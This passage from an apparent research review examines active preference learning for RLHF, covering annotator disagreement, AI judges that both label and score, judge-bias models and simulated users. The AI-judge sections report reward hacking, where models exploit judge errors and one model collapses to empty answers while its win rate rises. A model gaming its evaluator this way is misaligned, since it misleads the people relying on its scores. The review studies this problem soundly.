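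*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model with normally distributed rewards. In that model, best-of-three answers can show whether people who like one option also tend to like another, which pairwise answers cannot.

A learner that has found the groups must still combine their answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous pairwise answers don't determine which option has the highest average reward. But if the learner has an answer from every group, it can recover the average by keeping only unanimous answers. Among these, the odds in favor of the first option are the product of the groups' separate odds, so the logarithm of the odds is the sum of the groups' reward differences.

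With three simulated groups who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, this raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. The learner can keep asking about a contested pair until all groups happen to agree, so the method differs from keeping the pairs with the highest agreement, which hurt learning in the study by Metcalf and colleagues. The learner also has to know which group each person belongs to.

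### Choosing whom to ask

If annotators share the same values but differ in reliability, a learner can choose who answers. In the set-up by Freedman and colleagues, the learner either acts, earning a reward it cannot see, or asks a "teacher" to compare two items. The teachers differ in β and in how much each query costs. The learner searches through possible sequences of future steps to decide when a question is worth its cost and whom to ask. The two items are always a random pair, so the learner does not choose the question.

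In their main test, a learner had to find the conference with the most relevant papers by asking three simulated professors, whose β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. They ran 20 versions of the task 25 times each. When the learner chose which professor to ask, it estimated relevance much more accurately and earned more reward than when professors were assigned at random. With random assignment, it typically failed to find the best conference.

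This difference is the equivalent of the active gain for annotators, but the test probably makes it unusually large because two of the three professors answered at random or nearly so. The professor with β = 0.01 picks the better of two kinds of paper only 52% of the time when their relevance differs by 7 points. Simpler learners that relied on this professor for a fixed number of steps still found the best conference, but they estimated relevance less accurately and earned less reward than the learner that chose whom to ask.

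In another simulation, the "teachers" were Covid tests that differed in price and accuracy, and the learner had to find the better of two vaccines. Active selection found it using few of the expensive tests. A learner that vaccinated people at every step without testing anyone earned slightly more reward but never learned which vaccine worked better.

The most reliable annotator is not always the best one to ask. Zhao and Jun describe a 2024 method by Liu, Shi and Sun, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which models labellers' expertise and uses D-optimal design, a way of choosing data to shrink the overall uncertainty about the reward weights. The precision that one Boltzmann-rational answer adds to an estimated reward difference is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better option:

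| True reward difference | Precision from an annotator with β = 1 | With β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

The reliable annotator is seven times as informative at a difference of 2. At a difference of 6, they almost never make a mistake, so their answers show which option is better but hardly anything about how much better. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about noisy teachers. The choices of annotator and query therefore depend on each other.

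Both also depend on knowing β. Freedman and colleagues gave the learner each professor's true β, so their test is a matched simulation for every teacher. They show how to estimate β by asking all teachers to compare the same pair. In a simulation with two teachers, whose β values were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25.

None of these experiments used people's answers, and all the teachers had the same reward function. In a crowd like the 70/30 owners, a learner that rated teachers' reliability by their agreement with its current reward estimate would query the cautious majority more and more often. The answers would become more consistent, and the learner's choice of teachers would seem to be working well by its own measure.

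## AI judges as stand-ins for people

Experiments on language models often use one AI model, called an *AI judge*, both to supply the preference labels and to score the result, so they can also seem to succeed by their own measure. Researchers use an AI judge because the oracle used in robotics needs a reward function, and nobody can write one down for a good essay or a helpful answer.

### Where the labels come from

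An AI judge can be wrong about the task because it only estimates what people would prefer, whereas a robotics oracle's reward function defines the task.

The simplest judge is a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to give each answer a score. If it always picks the higher-scoring answer, it is as consistent as the noiseless oracle, but it can be systematically wrong about which answer people would prefer.

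Experimenters can also add Boltzmann noise to the scores. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula. Their learner assumes the same formula, so the noise is matched, but the reward probably isn't, because Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the learner's nine-billion-parameter model. They chose a large judge hoping that its complicated preferences would make the results more likely to carry over to people.

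The third kind is a general language model prompted with written criteria. It has no explicit reward function or β, and its judgment may depend on the wording of the prompt or on which answer comes first.

The choice between the first two kinds matters when people disagree. Suppose a reward model has learned from the previous section's crowd of robot owners, 65% of whom pick the wide path in query A. The model gives that path a reward 0.63 higher than the quick path's.

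| Annotator | How often it picks the wide path | What happens to the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The real crowd | 65% | Each owner mostly repeats their own choice |
| Reward model, higher score wins | 100% | It disappears |
| Reward model with Boltzmann noise | 65% | It becomes random noise |

The noisy version gets the average right, but it contains no hurried owners who consistently prefer the quick path. Tests with either version therefore can't show how well active learning works with annotators whose preferences differ.

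Asghari and colleagues report that their learner, using fewer than 20,000 labels, matched a conventional one that had used 200,000. For each prompt, the learner generates 16 answers and requests a label for the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagree most. In one example, the prompt is to classify a comment as positive or negative. The networks disagree least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral."

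This tenfold saving reflects more than active selection, because the conventional learner collects all its labels before training starts, while the new one keeps updating as labels arrive. A fairer baseline is the paper's online learner that picks two of the 16 answers at random. Its plotted results fall below those of the active version, but the paper does not report how many labels active selection saved compared with it.

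### When the judge also marks the exam

Asghari and colleagues scored their models by win rate, the average probability that an answer from the trained model beats one from the original model. The same simulated annotator that supplied the labels also computed this probability. In robotics that is harmless, but here the judge's reward has two parts:

judge's reward = people's reward + judge's error

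A model trained on the judge's labels can raise its score by giving answers that people value more or by benefiting from the judge's errors. Suppose active selection raises the answers' value to people by 0.6 and adds another 0.8 to the score through the judge's errors, while random selection adds 1.0 and 0.1. The judge's scores would put active selection ahead by 0.3, although people would be 0.4 worse off with it. Scoring with a second judge that shared half of the first one's errors would remove only part of the problem, since random selection would lead by 0.05 instead of 0.4.

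Shared scoring doesn't always favour active selection. It favours whichever learner picks up more of the judge's errors.

These errors can be extreme. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, to be harmless according to a safety-focused reward model called Beaver. In 16 sample answers, the average length fell from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps. By step 300, 15 of the 16 answers were empty, and from step 500 they all were. The win rate nevertheless rose from 50% to over 70%.

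### *Random Is Hard to Beat*

Oh and colleagues compared active and random selection in online *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In the online version, the model generates these answers as it trains. Active selection first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model. Random selection drew pairs uniformly.

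They mention a separate judge for evaluation when describing their method, but according to their description of the metrics, the judge that labelled the data in each experiment also computed the win rate. As an outside check, they measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

A repeat of the experiment for harmlessness used four judges and the same three language models. The table gives the active gain in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

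| Judge | Active gain in win rate | Active gain in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (small reward model) | +13.4 | +8.6 |
| Beaver (safety reward model) | +7.5 | +3.3 |
| Skywork (stronger reward model) | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini (prompted judge) | −9.7 | +0.6 |

Whether active selection beats random selection depends on the judge. The large gains with DeBERTa and Beaver come mostly from a few random-selection runs that collapsed, and with three runs per condition, one collapse can heavily skew an average. With GPT-5-mini, random selection had the higher win rate for all three language models, even though active selection had the higher benchmark accuracy for all of them.

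For general instruction following, Oh and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family:

| Judge for labels and scores | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

A model no better than its starting point would win 50% of the time, so by this measure active selection did not improve the model with two of the judges. It also took 20 times as long per round of queries.

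Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit here, because a modern model's own answers already provide a rich pool for random sampling. They tested only one active method, on models with up to seven billion parameters.

### *ActiveUltraFeedback*

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, and the learner picked two of the answers for labelling. A prompted judge then scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one.

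Melikidze and colleagues used the judge's labels to train a language model, which they tested on four benchmarks, and a separate reward model, which they tested on a fifth. The judge did not score these tests. The table shows the difference from random selection, on scales from 0 to 1.

| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Language model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model |
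|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax: most uncertain preference | 2 | −0.030 | +0.019 |
| DTS: two answers that are each plausibly the best | 2 | −0.023 | −0.054 |
| MaxMinLCB: a strong answer and its closest rival | 2 | −0.030 | −0.048 |
| DRTS: one plausibly best, one plausibly worst | 2 | +0.081 | +0.034 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible difference | 2 | +0.074 | +0.061 |
| MaxMin: highest and lowest mark | 30 | +0.065 | +0.040 |
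| DeltaQwen: always a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | +0.091 | −0.178 |

They treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first score and 0.02 in the second as significant. By that standard, the three older active methods did worse than random selection for the language model, and the two new ones, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did better. The new methods with 5,000 to 10,000 labels also beat random selection with 60,000.

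AlpacaEval 2, one of the four language-model benchmarks, itself relies on an AI judge. It accounts for 57% of the gain over random selection with DRTS and 68% with DeltaUCB. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains are still 0.047 with DRTS and 0.031 with DeltaUCB, so preferences shared by AI judges can't explain the whole result.

DeltaQwen did not use the judge. It treated the larger model's answer as the better one, yet it produced the best language model. Much of the benefit for language models seems to come from showing the model a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, whether or not anyone labels them. DeltaQwen did badly for the reward model, and it lost its lead with two other training methods.

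### How much of the disagreement is due to the judge

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since in both, at least some established active methods fail to beat random selection. They differ on whether a better method can beat it, and the annotator could contribute to this disagreement in two ways.

One difference is how reliably the judge can answer. Melikidze and colleagues explain that the older methods often compare two strong answers, which gives a noisy signal, while DRTS and DeltaUCB pair a strong answer with a much weaker one. With answers from 30 models of very different quality, the judge's marks should often be far apart. Oh and colleagues took both answers from the same model, and their prompted judge had to name a winner even if the two were almost equally good. Their active method also looked for large differences, but it may have found few that the judge could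 detect.

The studies also differ in who scores the result. Oh and colleagues base their main conclusion on win rates scored by the same judge that labelled the data, while Melikidze and colleagues use outside benchmarks. The results with GPT-5-mini show that this can matter, since the benchmarks slightly favoured active selection. Having a different judge rescore the finished models would show how much of the disagreement comes from using the same judge for labelling and scoring, and would require no new training.

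### Modelling how a judge departs from people

Because selection can upset the balance of a judge's errors, as the reweighting formula showed earlier, Du and colleagues include those errors in the model that selects the queries. For one reward weight θ, people and the judge choose the first answer with probabilities

P(person) = σ(Xθ)

P(judge) = σ(Xθ + Wa)

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) and X is the difference between the two answers' features. W describes the kind of query on which the judge deviates, and a is the size of the deviation. The learner estimates θ and a together from many judge labels and a smaller set of trusted human ones.

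A judge label is useful only if the learner can tell whether θ or a produced it. Du and colleagues measure this by the *effective information* about θ:

effective information = A − C² / D

A is the information about θ if the deviation were known, D is the information about the deviation, and C measures how much the two overlap.

Suppose the judge leans towards whichever answer comes first, so that W is 1 for every query, and the better answer's feature is always higher by 2. If the learner always lists the better answer first, the judge's labels reveal only the sum 2θ + a, and no number of them can separate the two. When the choice probabilities are near 50%, each label contributes about 1 to A, 0.5 to C and 0.25 to D:

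| Queries with the better answer first | A | C | D | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

A design based only on A rates all three mixes equally. Du and colleagues propose *nuisance-adjusted optimal design* (NAOD), which ranks the last one highest. NAOD also gives more weight to reward errors that would change a language model's answers.

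In a simulation where the form of the judge's bias was known, the policy risk, scaled by the number of labels, was 0.43 with NAOD, 0.53 with random selection and 1.14 with a matched design that ignored the bias when choosing queries. Active selection that ignored the bias had more than twice the risk of random selection, even though every learner corrected for the bias afterwards. In another simulation, leaving the bias out of the final fit raised the risk from 0.70 to 27.6.

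NAOD requires the form of the deviation, which in practice has to be estimated from earlier queries that both people and the judge have answered. With a quarter as many of these queries as new judge labels, NAOD did worse than the design that ignored the deviation. The two did about equally well when there were as many earlier queries as new labels, and NAOD did clearly better when there were twice as many.

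### The replay on Chatbot Arena

Du and colleagues then tested NAOD on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using people's votes and the recorded answers of 17 AI judges. They combined five budgets of human votes (32 to 512) with three budgets of judge answers (256 to 1,024), and ran each of the 15 combinations on 15 random splits of the data. The table gives averages over judges, budgets and splits.

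| How the judge's answers are chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Log-likelihood of held-out votes | Accuracy on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new votes or judge answers | 8.86 | −0.6752 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | −0.6727 | 58.22% |
| Entropy sampling | 13.42 | −0.6784 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | −0.6703 | 58.19% |
| Matched design that ignores the deviation | 2.81 | −0.6705 | 58.21% |
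| NAOD | 1.99 | −0.6699 | 58.27% |

NAOD had 29.1% less regret than the matched design and did better in 14 of the 15 splits. The reduction was 50% with 32 votes and 256 judge answers, but only 15% with 128 votes and 1,024 judge answers. It also varied between judges and tended to be larger where the matched design was worse at separating the judge's deviation from people's preferences.

NAOD reduced regret by 59% compared with random selection. Entropy sampling was worse than collecting no new labels. Even the design that ignored the deviation beat random selection, which it had not done in the simulation. The judges' real errors were therefore less harmful to active selection than the ones Du and colleagues had constructed.

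The active methods chose which AI judge answers to use, not which human votes to collect, so the experiment measures how much active selection helps when querying AI judges.

The regret is also a proxy, because it measures how far the answers favoured by the learned reward differ from those favoured by a reference reward. Du and colleagues fitted this reference reward to 8,575 other votes. A learner can therefore do well by matching the reference reward, including any errors it contains about the voters' preferences.

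The gain is much smaller on the held-out votes, which provide a more direct check. NAOD's improvement over the log-likelihood of a coin toss (−0.693) was about 14% larger than random selection's. The difference in accuracy was 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.17.

The same 8,575 votes were also used to learn how each judge deviates, and they do not count towards the budgets. There are at least eight times as many votes as judge answers the learner could select, which is well within the range where NAOD did better in the simulations. A team without such votes would have to pay for them first.

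### Active selection on labels given by people

Other researchers have let the learner choose among labels already collected from people, which comes closer to testing whether active selection saves people's time. Gleave and Irving tried this early on and found no benefit over random selection. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to redundancy. Labelling usually happens in batches, and the queries with the highest information gain at any one moment tend to be similar.

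Their method therefore adds a second term to the information gain, which rewards prompts unlike those already labelled. The method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on summaries of Reddit posts and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. The second term doesn't depend on any model of how people answer, so a wrong noise model should harm it less.

These gains appeared despite noisy labels. Melo and colleagues note that labellers in such datasets typically agree only 60–75% of the time. If every labeller were equally reliable on every pair, each would pick the more popular answer 72–85% of the time. The error rate would then be 15–28%, compared with 10% in B-Pref's Mistake setting.

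Zhao and Jun ran a more recent test on the human choices in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Their learner kept a small language model fixed and trained only a linear reward on top of it, asking for 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, their active method predicted held-out human choices more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. They show this result only in a plot and don't state the size of the gain.

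Unlike the saving in their theoretical example, this gain can't come from repeating one near-tied query, because each pair has only one recorded label. It must come from choosing different pairs.

They also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and had two other reward models score the choices. Their method scored higher than random selection with both judges and at all three label budgets, though some of the intervals across their comparisons included zero. People supplied the labels, and the models that scored the answers had no part in the labelling, so the learner could not gain by copying its annotators' errors.

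Zhou and Biyik suspected that mixed preferences removed the gain on their crowd labels. These text datasets also pool many people's answers but show a gain, so mixed preferences do not always remove it.

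## Simulated annotators built from human data

Researchers can also build a simulated annotator from recorded human answers and query it as often as they like. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) call for such models in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*. They consider B-Pref's faulty annotators a promising step, but object that the faults are not based on research on cognitive biases or on human data.

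### Personal, contextual and dynamic

Lindner and El-Assady argue that a model of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A personal model accounts for differences in personality and expertise. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task well but still able to judge it, given a suitable interface. A contextual model accounts for the setting and its social norms. A doctor, for example, may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. A dynamic model changes during a session as people learn, tire or lose interest.

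To be personal, a simulation needs many different annotators whose differences come from real people. Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people per test with different weights, but the weights were random numbers between −1 and 1. To be contextual, a simulated annotator needs more information than the rewards of the two options, such as how the screen presents them. To be dynamic, it needs a memory, so that its answers can depend on earlier queries. Memory is especially important for measuring the active gain, because active and random learners show an annotator different sequences of queries.

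Lindner and El-Assady list 18 open research questions but do not build a simulator. They also acknowledge that simple models are popular because they make learning tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make it harder.

### Five habits measured in people

*Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) starts with a perfect oracle and makes its feedback more like a person's. The oracle judges single actions instead of comparing two, answering +1 if the robot took the best available action and −1 if it did not. Five settings then change how often, how late, how strictly and how accurately it responds, and with what bias.

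To find realistic values for the oracle's five settings, Huang and colleagues had 22 people teach a robot arm to lower a cup over a small ball-shaped robot. For 20 minutes, each person pressed one button for good actions and another for bad ones. The researchers calculated the five settings from these button presses. Each participant then watched the oracle judge the robot and moved sliders until the oracle seemed to behave as they had.

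| Habit | How Huang and colleagues measured it | Correlation with the value people set themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of actions that received feedback | Not tested |
| Delay | Time from the start of the latest action to the feedback | −0.15 |
| Strictness | How good an action had to be to earn praise | −0.01 |
| Bias | Share of praise compared with the share of best actions | 0.63 |
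| Accuracy | Share of actions judged as the perfect oracle would | 0.33 |

Only the correlation for bias was statistically significant. People tended to overrate themselves on the other parameters. Seven set their delay to almost zero, though nobody had responded instantly, and eight set their accuracy to at least 99%. Self-reports are therefore a poor substitute for recorded answers.

The result for strictness may partly come from the formula, which is

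strictness = ½ × (average rank of praised actions + average of (1 − rank) for criticised actions)

where the best action has rank 1 and the worst has rank 0. Suppose the robot takes each of its five actions equally often. A teacher who praises only the best action scores ½ × (1 + 0.625), or 0.81. A teacher who praises everything except the worst action scores ½ × (0.625 + 1), which is also 0.81. In this case the formula can't tell the strictest teacher from the most lenient.

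In a separate simulation with a taxi game, Huang and colleagues changed one of the oracle's feedback habits at a time. Rare, late or inaccurate feedback slowed learning, and a very lenient oracle prevented it. Bias made little difference unless the oracle gave only praise. Huang and colleagues chose the oracle's settings themselves, and did not check whether an oracle with the participants' measured values would teach a robot as well or as badly as the participants did.

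The model's settings differ between people but stay fixed over time, so it can't reproduce the behavior of one participant who tolerated mistakes at first and became harsher as the robot improved. The model would also need changes before it could answer comparison queries. Frequency could become the share of queries a person skips, and bias could become a preference for one side of the screen, but strictness has no obvious equivalent.

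### Choice models fitted to recorded answers

Another way to build a simulated annotator is to take a formula for how people choose and find the parameters that make people's recorded answers most likely. The fitted formula can then generate answers to new queries. Ghosal and colleagues fitted only β this way.

*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) fits a formula in which an option's appeal depends on the other options shown with it. For example, a robot's owner might be torn between the wide path around the vase and the quick one. Adding a third path, as slow as the wide one but closer to the vase, could make the wide path look better. Queries with two options are less prone to such effects. Queries with three options can reveal hidden groups of annotators, but a learner that ignores context effects might mistake those effects for differences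 in annotators' values.

Cognitive scientists have more detailed models of how people compare options. According to *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, these models are so hard to compute with that preference learning has had to use simplified versions.

Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, built a much fuller simulation at Google. New users of YouTube Music see a series of artists and select the ones they like, and the service chooses each artist in light of the earlier answers. The simulation works as follows:

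1. It draws a user's country, device and similar details from the real distribution.
2. A neural network generates the user's favourite artists. Hsu and colleagues trained it on what real users listened to in the weeks after signing up.
3. The service's query algorithm shows the simulated user an artist.
4. A response model predicts whether the user selects or skips the artist, and whether they carry on or quit. Both predictions depend on the user's details and on the session so far.
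5. The algorithm updates its estimate of the user's taste, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the user quits.

What people listened to later gives evidence of their taste beyond their answers, which alone make it hard to tell an unusual preference from a mistake. This evidence isn't fully independent, since the first recommendations depend on those answers, but Hsu and colleagues expect the influence to shrink over time.

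A fitted model can predict poorly when the query algorithm changes, because a new algorithm may show people artists, or sequences of artists, that are rare in the recorded sessions. Hsu and colleagues therefore used sessions from several algorithms, and they report that the simulation reliably predicted how new algorithms performed with live users. A simulated annotator fitted to answers to random queries would have the same problem. Its training data would include few of the unusual queries that an active learner selects, so its predictions would be least accurate on the queries that most affect the active gain.

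### Fatigue, practice and response time

There is little data for simulating annotator fatigue. In their paper on real human feedback, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in reward learning. They cite survey research in which people answered very differently late in a long task. Practice has the opposite effect, because annotators may not know the task at first and then see much the same thing repeatedly. Lowering β with every query in a simulation would therefore mean guessing the size of the effect, and perhaps also its direction early on.

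Response time also varies from seconds to minutes per query. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which one annotator departed from the usual schedule and disrupted the training. Tests with a simulated annotator that answers instantly can't reveal problems caused by the timing of answers.

Quitting is easier to measure, so Hsu and colleagues could include it. It could also change the active gain considerably. Suppose an active query provides twice as much information as a random one, but 10% of people quit after each active query and 2% after each random one. If the learner plans 20 queries, the average person answers 8.8 active ones or 16.6 random ones. Active selection then yields 6% more information in total than random selection, compared with 100% more if a simulated annotator never quits.

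### Language models that play individual people

Experimenters can also give a language model a description of a person and have it answer in that person's place. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *PRISM-X*, for which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how they wanted AI to behave. In one version it read the participant's four conversations and ranked the chatbots, and in the other it held the conversations itself.

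The table compares these rankings with the participants' own. The last column is calculated from the rank correlations that Kirk and colleagues report.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite chatbot | Pairs of chatbots in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40% | 61% |
| The same person's ratings | 69% | 79% |

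The last row is a ceiling, but it is probably a little high, because people gave the ratings and the ranking in the same sitting and might have agreed with themselves less after a week. Even so, GPT-4o was much closer to guessing than to this ceiling.

GPT-4o also had a strong position bias. After its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while the participants' choices were spread almost evenly. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias averaged out across chatbots. If an active learner always listed the option it currently rated highest first, the bias would consistently reinforce that rating.

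The simulated people were much more alike than the real ones, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing, so a test with them would understate how much annotators differ. The effect of flattery also differed. In real conversations, flattery by the user made the chatbot more flattering at the next turn, but when GPT-4o played the user, its flattery made the chatbot less flattering.

Kirk and colleagues describe their approach as widely used but fairly naive. A larger comparison suggests that the problem extends beyond GPT-4o. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people who used AI agents to complete 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and rarely showed realistic frustration. They also gave more positive feedback than people did, and the agents succeeded more often with simulated users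 than with people.

Training a model specifically to simulate users seems to work better than prompting one to do so. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tests trained simulators on 909 real conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. At every model size, their ratings correlated better with the users' own ratings than those of prompted models did. The simulators rated an assistant's performance rather than answering comparison queries chosen by a learner.

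### What counts as a good match

Studies of simulated annotators judge the simulator by at least three standards. Some studies measure how often it gives the same answer as a person. Others check whether it makes the same kinds of mistakes as people, equally often and on the same kinds of queries. A third standard is whether the same method performs best in experiments with the simulator and in experiments with people.

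A simulator can do well on single answers because it lacks human mistakes. Suppose people pick the better option 75% of the time on every query. A noiseless oracle agrees with a person 75% of the time. A simulator that also makes mistakes 25% of the time, independently of the person, agrees only when both are right or both are wrong:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

The second simulator reproduces people's error rate exactly, yet an experimenter who looked only at agreement would choose the oracle.

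Matching the pattern of human errors on every query is the most demanding standard. A simulator that gave each answer with the same probability as people, regardless of what came before, would also identify the right winner on average. Experimenters would need many human answers to each query to check this, so in practice they compare summaries such as the overall error rate. Annotators can have the same overall error rate even if they err on entirely different queries.

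Identifying the best method is closest to what researchers want from a simulation, and a simulator can do this without predicting individual human answers accurately. However, passing a test of this ability supports using the simulator only for methods similar to those tested. A simulator that ranks training algorithms correctly on a fixed set of queries may still be wrong about active selection.

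### How 90% agreement can mislead

Suppose the household robot can ask 1,000 queries and already predicts the owner's preference correctly in 900 of them. The other 100 depend on whether the owner would welcome a detour through the hall. The owner would be happier with the detour because it keeps the robot away from the vase. But in a short clip the robot seems to be leaving the room, so the owner always picks the other path. A simulated annotator with the correct reward always picks the detour. On the other 900 queries, the annotator and the owner give the same answers, so they agree on 90% of random queries.

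The learner has a budget of five queries, and one answer about the detour is enough to predict all 100 cases. The active learner asks about the detour immediately, since it can already predict everything else. The random learner has a 41% chance of asking about it at least once. If it doesn't, it has to guess and is right half the time. The table shows how often each learner predicts what the owner would really be happier with.

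| Who answers | Active selection | Random selection | Active gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annotator | 100% | 97% | +3 points |
| Owner | 90% | 93% | −3 points |

The simulation gets the sign of the gain from active selection wrong because active selection queries only the 10% of cases where the two annotators disagree. Random selection often misses these cases, so it collects fewer of the owner's misleading answers.

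This example is extreme, and disagreement is not always so harmful. If the owner disliked the detour and the simulator's reward was wrong, the active learner would learn this sooner than the random one, and the real gain would also be +3 points. If the disagreements fell on queries that the robot could already predict, active selection would avoid them. The agreement rate on random queries is the same in all these cases, so to distinguish them, experimenters would have to measure agreement on the queries that the active learner selects and find out whether people are satisfied with the resulting behaviour.

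### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early check of whether a simulation ranked methods as people did. Their simulated annotators compared two answers to an instruction. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but the researchers considered it too consistent, so they combined 13 simulated annotators, made from different language models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the labels during training.

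Before the reversals, the pool agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, while another person agreed 66% of the time. The reversals would reduce the pool's agreement to about 58%. A single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, which made it a better annotator than the pool by agreement alone.

The single prompt was worse than the pool at reproducing the effects of training, though. Dubois and colleagues trained language models to score ever higher on a reward learned from each kind of label. With labels from people, the answers improved up to a point and then got worse, because the models exploited errors in the learned reward. The pool reproduced this decline, but the single prompt did not. With the single prompt, generating 1,024 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one also appeared to work much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas PPO did better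 with labels from people.

| | People | 13 annotators with reversals | Single GPT-4 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often an answer differs from the majority of three others | 35% | 43% | 10% |
| Answers get worse after too much training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Win rate of PPO, judged by people | 55% | 43% | 50% |

The last row shows a drawback of the more realistic pool. The model that PPO started from already won 44% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, so training on the pool's labels did not improve it, although training on the single prompt's more consistent labels did. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the noisy pool is better for comparing methods, and the consistent prompt is better for training a model that people will use.

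Dubois and colleagues' main result is a rank correlation of 0.98 between systems' win rates in simulation and with people. This includes systems that are easy to rank, such as GPT-4 at the top and LLaMA 7B, a base model not tuned to follow instructions, at the bottom. For the models they trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94. Their published results include six such models, two of which were trained without preference labels. The other four ranked in the same order in simulation and with people, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Dubois and colleagues also selected the human annotators, keeping the 16 of 34 crowdworkers whose judgments matched the researchers' own more than 70% of the time.

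All the methods learned from answers to the same 10,000 instructions, so the check does not cover query selection. The reversals are also equally likely on every query, which is a mild fault for active selection. Dubois and colleagues showed that noise can change which training method seems best, but testing an active learner would also require a simulation that places the noise on the queries where human annotators are noisy.

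### Later checks of which method wins

*PRISM-X* later repeated this kind of check against people. Its simulated participants predicted individual favourites poorly, but their overall scores for the four chatbots correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those of the real participants. Even the more accurate version of the simulation, which was given people's own conversations, put the top two chatbots in the wrong order. This was the most important comparison for personalisation, because one chatbot was trained on each participant's own preferences and the other on everyone's. The real participants' scores for the two differed by only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

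The results can also depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) keeps the AI agent fixed and changes only the simulated user. The agent's success rate differed by almost 9 percentage points depending on which of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played the user. If two methods were tested with different simulators, a difference of that size between them could come entirely from the simulators. Even if the methods share a simulator, repeating the test with others would show whether the same method still wins.

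*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) is more encouraging, and its method, UserAlign, does choose queries. It asks a person to make a few comparisons, then picks from a pool the text or image that should suit them best. One kind of simulated user followed the Bradley-Terry model, another was consistent and a third used GPT. The improvements seen in simulation carried over to a blinded test in which people answered 10 queries about food or 20 about images. In the final stage, people also judged a candidate from a random method. Beating a randomly chosen candidate is easier than beating the same learner with random queries, so this result alone doesn't measure the gain from choosing queries actively.

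### Making people answer as the model assumes

Researchers can also try to make people's answers more like those of a simulated annotator. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rules of a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People then compared pairs of short paths, and the researchers tried to bring the answers closer to one of two preference models. In one, people add up the rewards in each path, and in the other, the regret model, they judge how far each path departs from the best possible decisions.

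One group of participants saw each path's total reward or regret on the screen. Another learned beforehand how to calculate these values. For the third, only the question changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it asked which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making. The table shows whether each group's answers were closer to the intended model than those of a control group.

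| Change | People per group | Adding up rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals shown on the screen | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
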